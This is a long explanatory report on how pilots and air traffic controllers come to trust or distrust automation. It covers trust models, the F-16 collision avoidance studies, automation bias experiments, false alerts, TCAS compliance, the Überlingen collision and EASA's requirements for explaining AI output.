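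The simplified equation leaves out some of the ways trust changes. Trust can rise again while a fault persists, once operators have learned to work around it, but it may never recover completely after a repair. Lee and See suggest that recovery is incomplete because an operator who has switched to manual control no longer sees the automation working. The same could happen to a pilot who turns off an autothrottle after a fault. If a system only suggests radio frequencies, however, the pilot can ignore its suggestions and still see whether they were right.

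In the plant experiments, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant error. A pilot can correct for an instrument that always reads 10 knots high, but can do little about one that is sometimes off by 3 knots in either direction. When a system starts out unreliable and later improves, people still trust it less than its new performance justifies.

Lee and See found no single level of reliability at which trust drops sharply, and the estimates they cite range from 60% to 90%. These estimates come from simulated systems that failed far more often than certified airliner systems do, so they are of little use for predicting how much pilots trust automation in airliners.

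Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, adapted Lee and Moray's trust equation for fighter aircraft, hoping that a cockpit computer could predict the pilot's trust and take on a suitable share of the work. They added the danger of combat and a longer memory for past events. Lee and Moray had used only the previous time step because going further back didn't improve the fit to their data. Raeth and Reising's reading of the literature suggested that danger and differences between pilots required a longer memory, but they acknowledged that the model still needed testing with pilots.

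### How researchers measure trust

Questionnaires are the most direct way to measure trust, because they are the only usual method in which people report the attitude itself. Jiun-Yin Jian and colleagues published a widely used one in 2000, in which people rate twelve statements about a system, some expressing trust and others suspicion, on a seven-point scale. But answering a questionnaire in flight interrupts the work, and answering it afterwards depends on memory.

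Behaviour is easier to record continuously than ratings of trust. Researchers can log how long a pilot leaves a system on, how quickly they respond to an alert, or how often they look at the raw data. In Muir and Moray's experiments, these measures agreed well with people's ratings. Operators used automation that they said they trusted, and monitored it less. But this agreement can't be assumed, as Lee and Moray's operators showed when they kept manual control until the plant failed. A pilot's use of a system also depends on workload, skill and the airline's procedures.

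Physiological measures include heart rate, brain activity and the skin's electrical conductance, which rises with sweating. Lee and See describe a gambling experiment in which people's skin conductance changed before risky choices, and they began to avoid those choices before they could say why the choices were bad. Such a signal might reveal a pilot's unease with a system earlier than a questionnaire would. But turbulence, a difficult landing or an argument with a colleague could produce the same signal, so researchers would need other evidence to attribute it to distrust.

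How closely trust ratings match behaviour may also depend on what people think they are working with. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants could delegate control of a pump to automation or to what they believed was another person, though the same automatic controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust ratings were more strongly related to delegation when participants thought they were dealing with automation. If pilots came to see a virtual co-pilot as a colleague, a trust questionnaire might predict their behaviour less well than it does for an autopilot.

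### The F-16 studies

Some of the best evidence from real aircraft concerns the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) on US Air Force F-16 fighters. When it predicts an imminent collision with the ground, it takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity), and returns control to the pilot. It is mainly meant to save pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness in a hard turn. It uses conventional software without machine learning.

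Pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, so it can save only those who accept it. Acceptance was a concern from the beginning, because fighter pilots were unlikely to welcome a system that takes the controls from them. Older systems only gave warnings, which could not help an unconscious pilot and were sometimes false alarms. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that the developers approached the problem of acceptance by ranking three principles, with "do no harm" first, "do not impede" second and avoiding a collision third.

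To find out what pilots would regard as interference, the developers had them fly towards terrain and pull up at their own limit of comfort. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped to identify recoveries they had started earlier or later than intended. The developers used these flights to work out a "nuisance budget", the time between when pilots stop regarding an automatic recovery as a nuisance and the last moment when the aircraft can still clear the ground.

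Earlier efforts had used height above the ground, which is a poor guide to urgency. An aircraft 500 feet above flat ground is five seconds from impact if it is descending at 100 feet a second, but only one second away at 500 feet a second. A height threshold set for the fast descent would interrupt the slow descent much too early, while one set for the slow descent would leave no time in the fast one.

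Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The interviews lasted between 20 minutes and an hour, and the researchers looked for common themes in the transcripts. Four reasons for trusting the system stood out:

- It avoided false alarms, which mattered most to the pilots. Once it had stopped interfering, they accepted it much more readily.
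- The pilots had seen it work in tests. The developers designed it to prevent up to 98% of the kinds of ground collision that had happened in the past.
- Two chevrons on the pilot's display move together as a recovery approaches, so the pilot can anticipate it.
- The recovery is the same wings-level pull-up that pilots learn in training.

The reasons fit Lee and See's three bases quite well. The test record and the lack of false alarms concern performance, while the chevrons and the familiar manoeuvre help pilots understand the process. Every pilot also knew the system's purpose. But these 15 test pilots had helped to develop the system and had seen far more of it than a squadron pilot would. The study also had no comparison group without chevrons or with a different manoeuvre, so the interviews can't show how much each feature contributed to trust.

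Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017), in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, interviewed operational F-16 pilots in the first year of a field study. The pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS, with some healthy scepticism. Its record of saving lives increased their trust. When it had faults, they tended to blame the hardware, which may have protected their trust in the logic that triggers it. To the researchers' surprise, pilots also said that an activation didn't harm the reputation of the pilot involved. Pilots who feared embarrassment would have had a reason to switch the system off.

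In a separate online survey of 142 active-duty F-16 pilots, those who considered Auto-GCAS more useful also reported using it more, and the correlation was strong. A single survey can't show whether pilots use the system because they find it useful or come to value it because they already fly with it.

Pilots came to know about Auto-GCAS's saves. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first, which involved an F-16 in Syria. By September 2016, Jackman's *Auto-GCAS Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot* had reported what was considered the fourth confirmed save. Popular Science later described two pilots who passed out over Nevada about six months apart and survived, according to the Air Force, because the system took over. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. This is the manufacturer's undated count, so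 the Air Force's current total may be higher.

A good record also creates a risk. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots who believed the system would always save them might fly more aggressively and use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could go. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how pilots fly. The system's designers assumed pilots would fly as they had before it existed, and a count of saves can't show whether they still do.

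Evidence of this kind is much harder to find for machine learning, because a field study would have to follow the same pilots or controllers through months of use, and few AI-based systems have been in operation long enough. In more recent theoretical work, *Trusting Automation* (Chiou and Lee, 2023) argues that calibration is too narrow an aim for increasingly capable automation. It proposes that designers support a continuing process of trusting, with automation that responds to the people it works with. This approach fits EASA's idea of collaboration better than the older model does, but it is harder to test because the system's behaviour changes along with the pilot's trust.

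### What aviation professionals say about AI

*Ethics for AI in Aviation* (Berlenga, 2025) reports on an EASA survey that asked 231 aviation professionals, not all of them pilots, how they would feel about AI at work. The survey closed in January 2024. All the respondents had some connection with AI, about three quarters worked with it directly, and most had more than ten years' experience. EASA recruited them through its own AI community and online channels, so they don't represent the industry as a whole.

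The survey presented eight imaginary scenarios and asked people to rate their comfort, trust and acceptance from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.58 for comfort, 4.34 for acceptance and 4.28 for trust, or 4.4 overall. Berlenga gives the midpoint of the scale as 3.5, but it is 4, so the scores are closer to neutral than the report implies. When EASA (2025) announced the results, it described the overall 4.4 as the acceptance score. It also said that about two thirds of respondents had rejected at least one scenario, but the report's count is 171 of 231, or 74%.

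The trust score combines different kinds of trust. In a scenario where AI monitors a pilot's physiological data, the trust question was about whether the data would stay private, and the average was 3.86. In a landing scenario, the question was about whether the system's decisions would be at least as safe as a pilot's. An airline could improve the first score with a better data policy, without changing how well the AI works.

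The landing scenario is the closest to teaming in a cockpit. A system trained on earlier flights estimates how likely it is that the crew will have to abandon the approach. When the estimate reaches a threshold, the system sounds a warning and starts a go-around by itself, which the pilot can override. Among those who answered each question, the results were:

| | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average score |
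|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 60% | 16% | 24% | 4.63 |
| Trust | 59% | 15% | 26% | 4.50 |
| Acceptance | 50% | 16% | 34% | 4.27 |

More people trusted the system's decisions than would accept it taking over. Those who rejected a takeover asked most often for human oversight, and many raised accountability. Better performance wouldn't necessarily change their minds, because a pilot can believe that a system makes good decisions and still not want to be held accountable for them.

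None of the respondents had used the system, and nothing was at stake when they answered. Experience with it might change their minds. After a hundred uneventful approaches, a pilot who had rejected the system might come to depend on it, while a single unnecessary go-around might lead one who had accepted it to switch it off.

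## When do crews trust a system too much or too little?

In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two opposite mistakes. Misuse is relying on automation too much, as when a pilot stops checking it and misses its errors. Disuse is neglecting automation that would help, as when a pilot switches off a warning that has given too many false alarms. They also used "abuse" to mean automating a task without considering the effect on the people who will work with the automation.

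Misuse can occur without overtrust, and disuse without undertrust. A pilot who doubts a system may still miss its errors because something else needs attention, and a pilot who ignores an alert may have correctly judged that it is rarely right.

### Complacency and automation bias

Researchers say people are complacent when they monitor an automated task less well than they would under manual control, and so miss its faults. Automation bias occurs when people rely on an automated cue instead of checking for themselves. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the system gave no alert, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

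Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on complacency and automation bias and argued that attention plays a central part in both. Complacency appears when people have several things to do at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They check the automated task less often because it seems to need less attention. Both experts and novices do this, and practice alone doesn't prevent it. Automation bias is similar in that people who have a recommendation from the system pay less attention to information that might contradict it. Some look at the contrary evidence without taking it in.

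Checking a gauge less often can be sensible. If a fault shows on the gauge for 10 seconds, a pilot who glances at it every 30 seconds will catch about a third of such faults. Glancing every 10 seconds would catch them all, but it would take three times as many glances and leave less time for other work. If the automation handles nearly every fault, the slower rate may be the better choice. A missed fault therefore isn't enough to show that the pilot was complacent. To judge that, researchers also have to work out how often the pilot should have looked.

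A wrong setting can be harder to catch when the display makes it look right. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, gives the example of an Airbus A320 that crashed near Strasbourg in January 1992. The pilots had apparently confused its two descent modes, in which the digits 33 mean different things. In Mosier's account, experienced pilots recognise patterns quickly, which works well for judging a runway through the window but badly when two modes look almost the same on a panel, because telling them apart takes deliberate reading.

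### The false engine fire

The best-known aviation experiment on automation bias is *Automation Bias*, a 1998 study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues. Twenty-five airline pilots flew simulated trips with displays similar to those of a Boeing 747-400. Automation loaded and carried out instructions from air traffic control, but the researchers made it load an altitude incorrectly, carry out a heading change incorrectly and set a wrong radio frequency. No alert drew attention to these failures. The pilots could find them by checking the displays, but missed them about 55% of the time.

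The researchers also had the system that displays engine data and alerts show a false engine fire warning, with no other signs of a fire. Before the flight, the pilots had been explicitly reminded that five other indicators were available. Virtually all of them shut down the engine anyway, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000), while Parasuraman and Manzey report in their review that all of them did. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

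Some pilots also falsely remembered seeing several indicators that confirmed the fire, and used them to justify the shutdown. Mosier calls this "phantom memory" and found it again in a later study with two-person crews. Experience may contribute, because a pilot who knows what usually accompanies a fire warning can mistake that expectation for something on the display.

Phantom memory makes automation bias hard to find by interviewing pilots. An investigator who relied on these pilots' accounts would have concluded that they had checked the other indicators. Teaching pilots to confirm a fire message probably wouldn't have been enough, since they already knew the rule and some believed they had followed it.

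The experiment had few pilots and only one false fire warning. It also had no group flying without the automation, so it can't show how many of the planted failures the pilots would have missed without it.

### Comparing people with and without an aid

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes an experiment published in 1999. The researchers gave 80 students a simplified flying task in which they kept a symbol on a moving target, watched four gauges, and pressed a button when their aircraft passed certain points on a map. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended a response. The researchers told these students that the aid was sometimes wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

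There were 100 events. The aid was right about 88, failed to announce 6, and gave a wrong instruction on 6. These are the average numbers of correct responses:

| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid right (88) | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Aid silent (6) | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| Aid wrong (6) | 2.1 | About 6, by subtraction |
| All (100) | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3% of them. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it 65% of the time, even though a gauge or map in front of them contradicted it. Students with the aid still did better overall, because they gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 ordinary events and about 6 fewer on the other 12.

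People made about 0.13 more correct responses for each event the aid handled properly, and about 0.52 fewer for each event it got wrong or missed. By a rough estimate, the aid would stop helping if it failed on about 20% of events. This assumes that people would behave the same way with a less reliable aid, though they would probably trust it less. It also assumes that every error matters equally. If the aid helps with radio calls but fails on engine fires, a few failures could outweigh all its benefits.

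The students underestimated the aid on average, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. They still relied on it too much, so correcting their beliefs about its reliability could have made the problem worse. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, with a correlation of 0.66 for commission errors. This is a concern for anyone designing a system to share responsibility with a pilot, although the correlation doesn't show whether the feeling or the errors came first.

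### Does accountability or a second person help?

The 1998 study also tested whether pilots would check the automation more often if the researchers made them accountable for how they used it. Making them accountable had no significant effect. But Mosier reports that pilots who felt more accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked more often and made fewer errors. These pilots may simply have been more careful.

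In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick found that students made fewer errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability may have helped students more than airline pilots because pilots already answer for the safety of a flight, so an experimenter can add little accountability.

Skitka describes an experiment in which adding a second crew member did not significantly change how often people missed events or followed wrong instructions from an automated aid. The 144 students worked alone or in pairs, and the second student in each pair helped to monitor while also doing multiplication problems. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the 6 events that the aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its 6 wrong instructions. A related NASA study with pairs of pilots also found automation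 bias, but it had no pilots working alone for comparison.

Skitka suggests that people may put in less effort when they share a task. In one experiment she cites, people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen as people who worked alone. If each pilot expects the other to be watching, two pilots and an alerting system may provide much less protection than three independent checks.

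The same experiment compared three kinds of training:

| What participants learned | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check it, and people tend to make omission and commission errors | 2.59 |

Only the last kind made a significant difference, and it didn't reduce omission errors. Adding the word "Verify" to each on-screen instruction had no effect. This makes sense if the two kinds of error have different causes. A wrong instruction gives a person something specific to check, but when the aid misses an event, there is no cue, so the person has to keep looking the whole time.

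Time pressure works against any of these remedies. In a 2007 experiment that Mosier summarises, pilots who saw conflicting information usually took longer and checked more. When they had to diagnose a problem quickly, they searched less thoroughly and were less accurate. Pilots feel that pressure when they get an engine fire warning, even if the fire procedure leaves time to check the other indicators.

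### Why a good alert can usually be wrong

Undertrust looks like the opposite problem, but it is harder to recognise. Suppose a dangerous event is present in 1 case in 1,000. An alert detects 99% of these events, and sounds falsely in 1% of the cases where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 cases, it would perform like this:

| | Event present | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert sounds | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
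| Alert is silent | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |

The alert is right 99 times out of 1,098, or about 9% of the time. Most alerts are false because cases without an event far outnumber cases with one. A well-calibrated pilot expects any given alert to be false but relies on the system when it is silent, because an event goes undetected in only about one in 99,000 cases without an alert.

Whether the pilot should act also depends on the harm each mistake would do. If the alert has a 9% chance of being right, acting is worthwhile when ignoring a real event would do more than about ten times as much harm as responding to a false alarm. Climbing a few hundred feet to avoid a collision easily meets that test. Shutting down an engine may not, because losing a healthy engine creates a new danger.

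The pilot can also check a second indicator. If it is just as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, the probability of the event rises from 9% to about 91% when both show it, and falls to about 0.1% when the second doesn't. The pilots' failure to use the five other fire indicators mattered so much because a single check could have changed which decision was right.

Designers can reduce false alerts by raising the alert threshold, but the system then misses more events. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a study of cockpit traffic displays, separates this choice of threshold from the system's ability to tell events from non-events. In the example, a higher threshold might reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1% and the detection rate to 90%. About 47% of alerts would then be correct, but the system would miss 10 events in every 100 instead of 1. Only a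 better sensor or algorithm could reduce both kinds of error at once.

### Controllers and false conflict alerts

Air traffic controllers have a system that warns them when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close. Many of its alerts are false, so researchers have worried about a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alerts lead people to respond late or not at all to real ones. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) notes that some mid-air collisions had been partly blamed on this effect, and that studies in health care had linked false alarms to it.

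The conference paper *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* used records of real traffic to test whether false alerts make controllers respond less readily to true ones. The study examined radar tracks around 497 alerts to determine whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft changed its path, how long the response took, and whether the aircraft lost their required separation. Overall, 47% of the alerts were false. But at facilities with more false alerts, controllers weren't slower to respond to true ones or more likely to ignore them, and aircraft didn't lose separation more often.

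Controllers often acted before the alert sounded, which probably explains much of the result. They watch the same traffic on radar, so they can spot a conflict themselves and judge an alert quickly. An alert that is right about half the time is also much more informative than the one in the example above. The study can't exclude a subtler effect, since radar tracks don't show what the controller thought of the alert.

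Much worse alerting systems are in use. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in upper airspace in West Africa, or nearly one a day. Experts classed 313 of them as false. Controllers would be right to stop expecting these alerts to be true, and training them to trust the alerts more would be harmful.

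That study distinguishes unjustified alerts from nuisance alerts, which are correct according to the system's settings but continue after the controller has dealt with the conflict. A nuisance alert can therefore be accurate about the aircraft's positions and still be of no use to the controller. Reducing both kinds mainly requires changing the system. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control*, a 2007 paper by FAA human factors specialists Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, recommended such changes to the alerts' algorithms and presentation.

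### Do pilots follow collision avoidance commands?

Airliners carry their own last defence against collisions, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS). It exchanges signals with the transponders of nearby aircraft and first warns the crew about traffic. If the danger grows, it issues a resolution advisory, a command to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. When both aircraft have TCAS, the systems coordinate so that one crew gets a command to climb and the other to descend.

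The logic assumes that a pilot starts to respond within five seconds and reaches a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the advisory comes 25 seconds before the aircraft would meet, a pilot who responds after five seconds climbs or descends about 500 feet in that time, while one who waits 15 seconds moves only about 250 feet.

In *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (2007), James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory used radar recordings from the Boston area to compare pilots' responses with those the system's logic assumes. Only 13% of responses met the assumption. In 63% of cases, pilots moved in the right direction but more slowly or less strongly than assumed. In the other 24%, they moved in the wrong direction.

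These figures are old and shouldn't be taken as the current rate. A later version of TCAS replaced the advisory "adjust vertical speed", which pilots had sometimes misread, with "level off". EUROCONTROL and the airline association IATA have published guidance for airlines on measuring compliance from their own flight data, which can show more about what a crew did than radar can.

Measured compliance depends heavily on how a study defines it. In total, 87% of the Boston responses failed the strict standard, but 76% were in the commanded direction. A pilot who responds weakly but in the right direction may be trying to avoid a violent manoeuvre with passengers standing in the aisle, which is different from deciding that the command is wrong.

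Kuchar and Drumm thought some of the opposite responses came from pilots who could see the other aircraft and judged that they didn't need to follow the advisory. They may often have been right, because most advisories don't precede a collision. But a pilot can look at the wrong aircraft, and can't see what the other crew is about to do. Maneuvering against the advisory also undoes the coordination the other crew depends on. Disobeying an advisory can therefore be a bad decision even when the pilot's low confidence in it is accurate.

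Airbus has since introduced an autopilot mode that flies the advisory. This removes much of the delay, but the crew must rely on the automation to carry out the manoeuvre and has only a few seconds to monitor it.

### Überlingen: two trusted sources

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 freighter collided near Überlingen, in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Both had a working traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS). Germany's accident investigation bureau, the BFU, describes the collision in its *Investigation Report* (2004).

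A controller in Zurich was handling the traffic alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance work had put his radar system into a reduced mode without its usual visual conflict alert, and had disabled his main telephone lines. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own equipment but couldn't reach him. He noticed the conflict late:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
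|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev |
| 8 | TCAS commands the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew followed TCAS and descended. The Tupolev's crew had already started down on the controller's instruction. One pilot pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb, but a colleague replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they kept descending. The controller had no display of TCAS commands and didn't know that he was contradicting one. He also gave the Tupolev's crew the wrong position for the other aircraft, which may have made them think there was a third aircraft.

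The Tupolev crew followed air traffic control over TCAS, which was consistent with their operations manual. The manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding a collision and TCAS as an additional one, and the BFU found that the rules for TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. Disuse of TCAS is therefore a poor description of what the crew did. They had good reasons to trust both sources, and even with better calibrated trust in either, they would not have known which to obey when the two disagreed.

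A similar conflict had nearly caused a collision between two Japan Airlines aircraft in January 2001. One crew followed a controller's instruction to descend despite a TCAS command to climb, while the other followed its TCAS command to descend. After Überlingen, the International Civil Aviation Organization made it explicit that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction. The rule works because crews can apply it in seconds and because both crews then follow the same source, which neither could ensure by judging the sources for itself.

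An AI-based adviser in the cockpit would be another source of advice that could conflict with existing ones, such as TCAS or a controller. If such a conflict could occur during an emergency, the operator needs to decide before the flight which source takes priority.

### What carries over to machine learning

All the experiments on pilots and controllers described above used conventional automation or simulated aids with planted errors. Some of their findings don't depend on how the system works. A busy pilot will look less often at a task that a system usually handles well, whether engineers wrote the system's rules or an algorithm learned them from data. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* describes cases in which relying too much on AI and autonomous systems led to harm ranging from false legal accusations to death, so automation bias isn't limited to older automation.

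The base-rate calculation also holds, but its inputs are less certain. Developers measure detection and false-alarm rates on test data, and those rates may change in weather or at airports that the data didn't represent. If the false-alarm rate in the example rose from 1% to 3%, the alert would be right 3% of the time instead of 9%. A crew could not easily notice the change, because nearly every alert would be false in either case.

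Machine learning probably makes the most difference to how crews check a system. The students had gauges that were always right, and the pilots had five other signs of fire. But a pilot who gets a recommendation to divert may have no comparable indicator, and may need several minutes to repeat the analysis. The check may also fail for the same reason as the system. For example, haze can hide the runway from both a camera and the pilot. If the second source always repeated the first one's false alerts, agreement between them would leave the probability that an alert is correct at 9%, instead of raising it to 91%.

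Training is also limited because an instructor can't list every input on which a learned model will fail. The training that reduced commission errors taught people about their own tendency to follow an aid. This more general training could carry over better to learned models, but its effect is modest and it doesn't reduce omission errors.

An automated system's first failure may be the most dangerous. A certified system should fail rarely, so a crew could use it for months before its first serious error. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment on this situation, which compared the effects of wrong and missing advice at the first failure, after the automation had repeatedly worked correctly. People in Skitka's experiments still followed an automated aid even though it failed about once every eight events.

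Recent aviation research still uses conventional automation. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (2025), van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues had 20 airline pilots fly a moving simulator to compare how quickly they noticed a gradual engine failure or ice build-up when flying by hand and on autopilot. There appears to be no 2025 or 2026 equivalent of the false engine fire study in which airline crews receive deliberately wrong advice from a learned system. Such an experiment would need errors typical of a learned model, like a confident recommendation based on an unfamiliar runway, because crews might find these harder to recognise than a false fire warning.

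## Can explanations and confidence displays correct trust?

Designers can try to correct misplaced trust by explaining how a system reached its output or by showing how confident it is. A confidence display has improved pilots' trust in at least one experiment. Explanations have worked less well. They often leave trust unchanged and don't reliably stop people from following bad advice.

A remedy might raise trust, improve its calibration (how closely trust matches what the system can do) or improve decisions, and it can do one of these without the others. The imaginary camera system described earlier finds the runway on 98% of approaches in clear air, 90% in haze and 70% in heavy rain. Suppose the pilot also has another source of guidance that works 80% of the time in any weather. A pilot who knows only the camera's 86% average will always use the camera and succeed 86% of the time. An explanation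 that raises this pilot's trust to 95% would not change the success rate, because the pilot was already using the camera on every approach. A display of the camera's success rate in the current weather would lead the pilot to switch sources in heavy rain, and success would rise to about 89%.

If the other source worked only 60% of the time, the camera would be the better choice in all weather. The display would still make the pilot's trust more accurate, but it wouldn't change which source to use.

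### What EASA asks of explanations

In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA distinguishes what engineers need in order to understand a model from "operational explainability", which is information for users about how the system reached its results. It asks for nothing new at Level 1A, where it expects the system to leave the user's work largely unchanged. For Level 1B and above, it sets ten objectives, numbered EXP-10 to EXP-19.

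The company seeking approval first works out which outputs need explaining (EXP-10) and then makes sure the explanations are clear and unambiguous (EXP-11). The other objectives cover five topics:

- Relevance (EXP-12): the user should be able to judge from the explanation whether a decision or action is appropriate. It might include the system's goal, the factors it weighed, any trade-off between cost and risk, and the sources of its data.
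- Level of detail (EXP-13 and EXP-14): this depends on the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. Users should be able to adjust it if the system allows customisation.
- Timing (EXP-15 and EXP-16): if the system is about to do something that affects the flight, such as lowering the landing gear, the crew should hear about it beforehand. In a time-critical situation, the explanation can come afterwards. Users should also be able to ask for more.
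- Validity (EXP-17): the company should ensure that each explanation is valid.
- Warnings (EXP-18 and EXP-19): the system monitors whether it is still within its approved operating conditions and whether its confidence is as high as expected. Training should cover what to do with the results, and users should learn of unsafe conditions early enough to act.

Validity may be the hardest of these to show for a learned model, and it is one of the few objectives for which EASA suggests no means of compliance. For example, a runway detector might highlight the edges of the runway as the reason for its output when it actually responded to the approach lights. A pilot would find the explanation sensible but could not tell from it that the detector might fail at an airport with different lights. A pilot who used this explanation to judge the output could be worse off than one who had no explanation.

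EASA argues for explanations partly because users who understand less of the system's logic may fail to trust it, and one of its reasons for explaining an action afterwards is to "reinforce trust". Neither reason depends on whether the system deserves more trust. EASA does acknowledge that an explanation warning of a malfunction won't raise trust, and it lists other influences on trust, such as the user's experience and how predictable the system is.

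### The users who need the check

For its objective on level of detail, EASA reasons that users who trust a system might accept a less detailed explanation, while those with low trust might ask for more detail before they accept its decision. This probably describes what people want, but as a design rule it would give the least information to the users who most need a reason to check.

Suppose a pilot has used a diversion assistant a hundred times without trouble, and the assistant has stopped showing the age of the weather report behind its recommendations and now gives only the name of the best airport. If the next report is four hours old, this trusting pilot could not see that, although a pilot who distrusted the system could. The trusting pilot would have no reason to ask for more detail and might count the flight as another success.

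EASA notes that long explanations take effort to absorb and that a busy pilot may get nothing from them. Time pressure and workload are therefore good reasons to shorten explanations, however much the pilot trusts the system. EASA's 2026 conference paper gives a better criterion than trust when it says that the level of explanation should fit "the safety and operational context". By that standard, a short explanation should keep whatever is most likely to expose a serious error, even if the user trusts the system.

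### A recommendation that left out the traffic

In one of the strongest recent experiments on advice to pilots, *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) had 32 airline pilots make diversion decisions in a desktop Airbus A320 simulator. A tablet beside the simulator listed nearby airports with their weather, runways, flying time and fuel remaining on arrival.

Each pilot used one of four versions of the system. The baseline version only showed the list once an emergency had occurred. A second recommended up to three airports at that point. A third, which the researchers called continuous support, was available throughout the flight and highlighted possible limitations, such as a wet runway, but made no recommendations. The fourth combined continuous support in normal flight with recommendations in an emergency.

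The version with recommendations also partly explained them. It displayed its criteria, which pilots could edit, and marked those that an airport failed or only just met. This is much of what EASA means by a relevant explanation.

The revealing scenario was a flight to Hamburg. About an hour before landing, a power failure closed the airport, and the system recommended Hanover, the usual alternative. Many other flights to Hamburg would also be heading for Hanover, but the system had no data on traffic. In the real event that inspired the scenario, Hanover had filled up. Zhang and colleagues counted a pilot as relying too much on the system if they chose Hanover without considering traffic:

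| Version | Pilots who relied too much |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Continuous support and recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Overreliance was six times as common with recommendations as with the baseline. The difference was statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.92 to 39, so the true ratio is very uncertain. Continuous support seems to have halved overreliance among pilots who got recommendations, from six to three. But if it had no effect, chance would produce a drop at least that large about 16% of the time.

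The researchers had told the pilots that the AI considered only the information in the table. Its explanation accurately showed why Hanover scored well, but a pilot could discover the problem only by thinking of a factor missing from the table. In the group with recommendations, the two pilots who thought of traffic were among the three who had set the recommendations aside and worked out their own options.

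The highlights caused a different problem by giving a minor fact too much emphasis, which can distort a decision even when the explanation is correct. Berlin was a reasonable choice, but its runways were slightly wet and the system marked the braking conditions in red. Pilots with the baseline version saw the same conditions without the colour, and either said they were not critical or didn't mention them. With the highlights, many pilots still thought the braking conditions were acceptable but found the colour hard to ignore. One said, "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good."

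The effects on speed depended on the scenario. After an engine failure, pilots with any of the three AI versions decided between 85 and 119 seconds faster on average than those with the baseline, although the evidence was weaker for recommendations alone. When a passenger had a suspected heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with the combined version decided 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance. Zhang and colleagues think continuous support let many pilots prepare a plan during normal flight, so they only had to see the system confirm it, whereas pilots with recommendations alone had to check an airport they had thought less about. When Hamburg closed, the pilots were under no time pressure and the versions made no significant difference.

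The study measured choices and decision times, not trust. In interviews, 17 pilots found recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. All of them accepted the highlights. Few asked how the algorithm worked, and only three wondered why it had given a particular recommendation. But 17 wanted to know what the system took into account, for example whether the flying time included the approach or the fuel figure included the final reserve. A clear definition of each column might be a useful explanation for these pilots.

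The "AI" in this study was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, not a learned model. The result is still relevant to machine learning, because a learned model with no data on traffic could not account for it either. The pilots decided alone, whereas in an airliner a colleague might have mentioned the traffic.

### Showing how confident the system is

Good advice is valuable to a pilot whose aircraft has iced up, but advice that identifies the wrong problem is dangerous because it can lead the pilot to do the opposite of what the aircraft needs. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall, but generally has to pull back on the controls if ice has made the tailplane stall.

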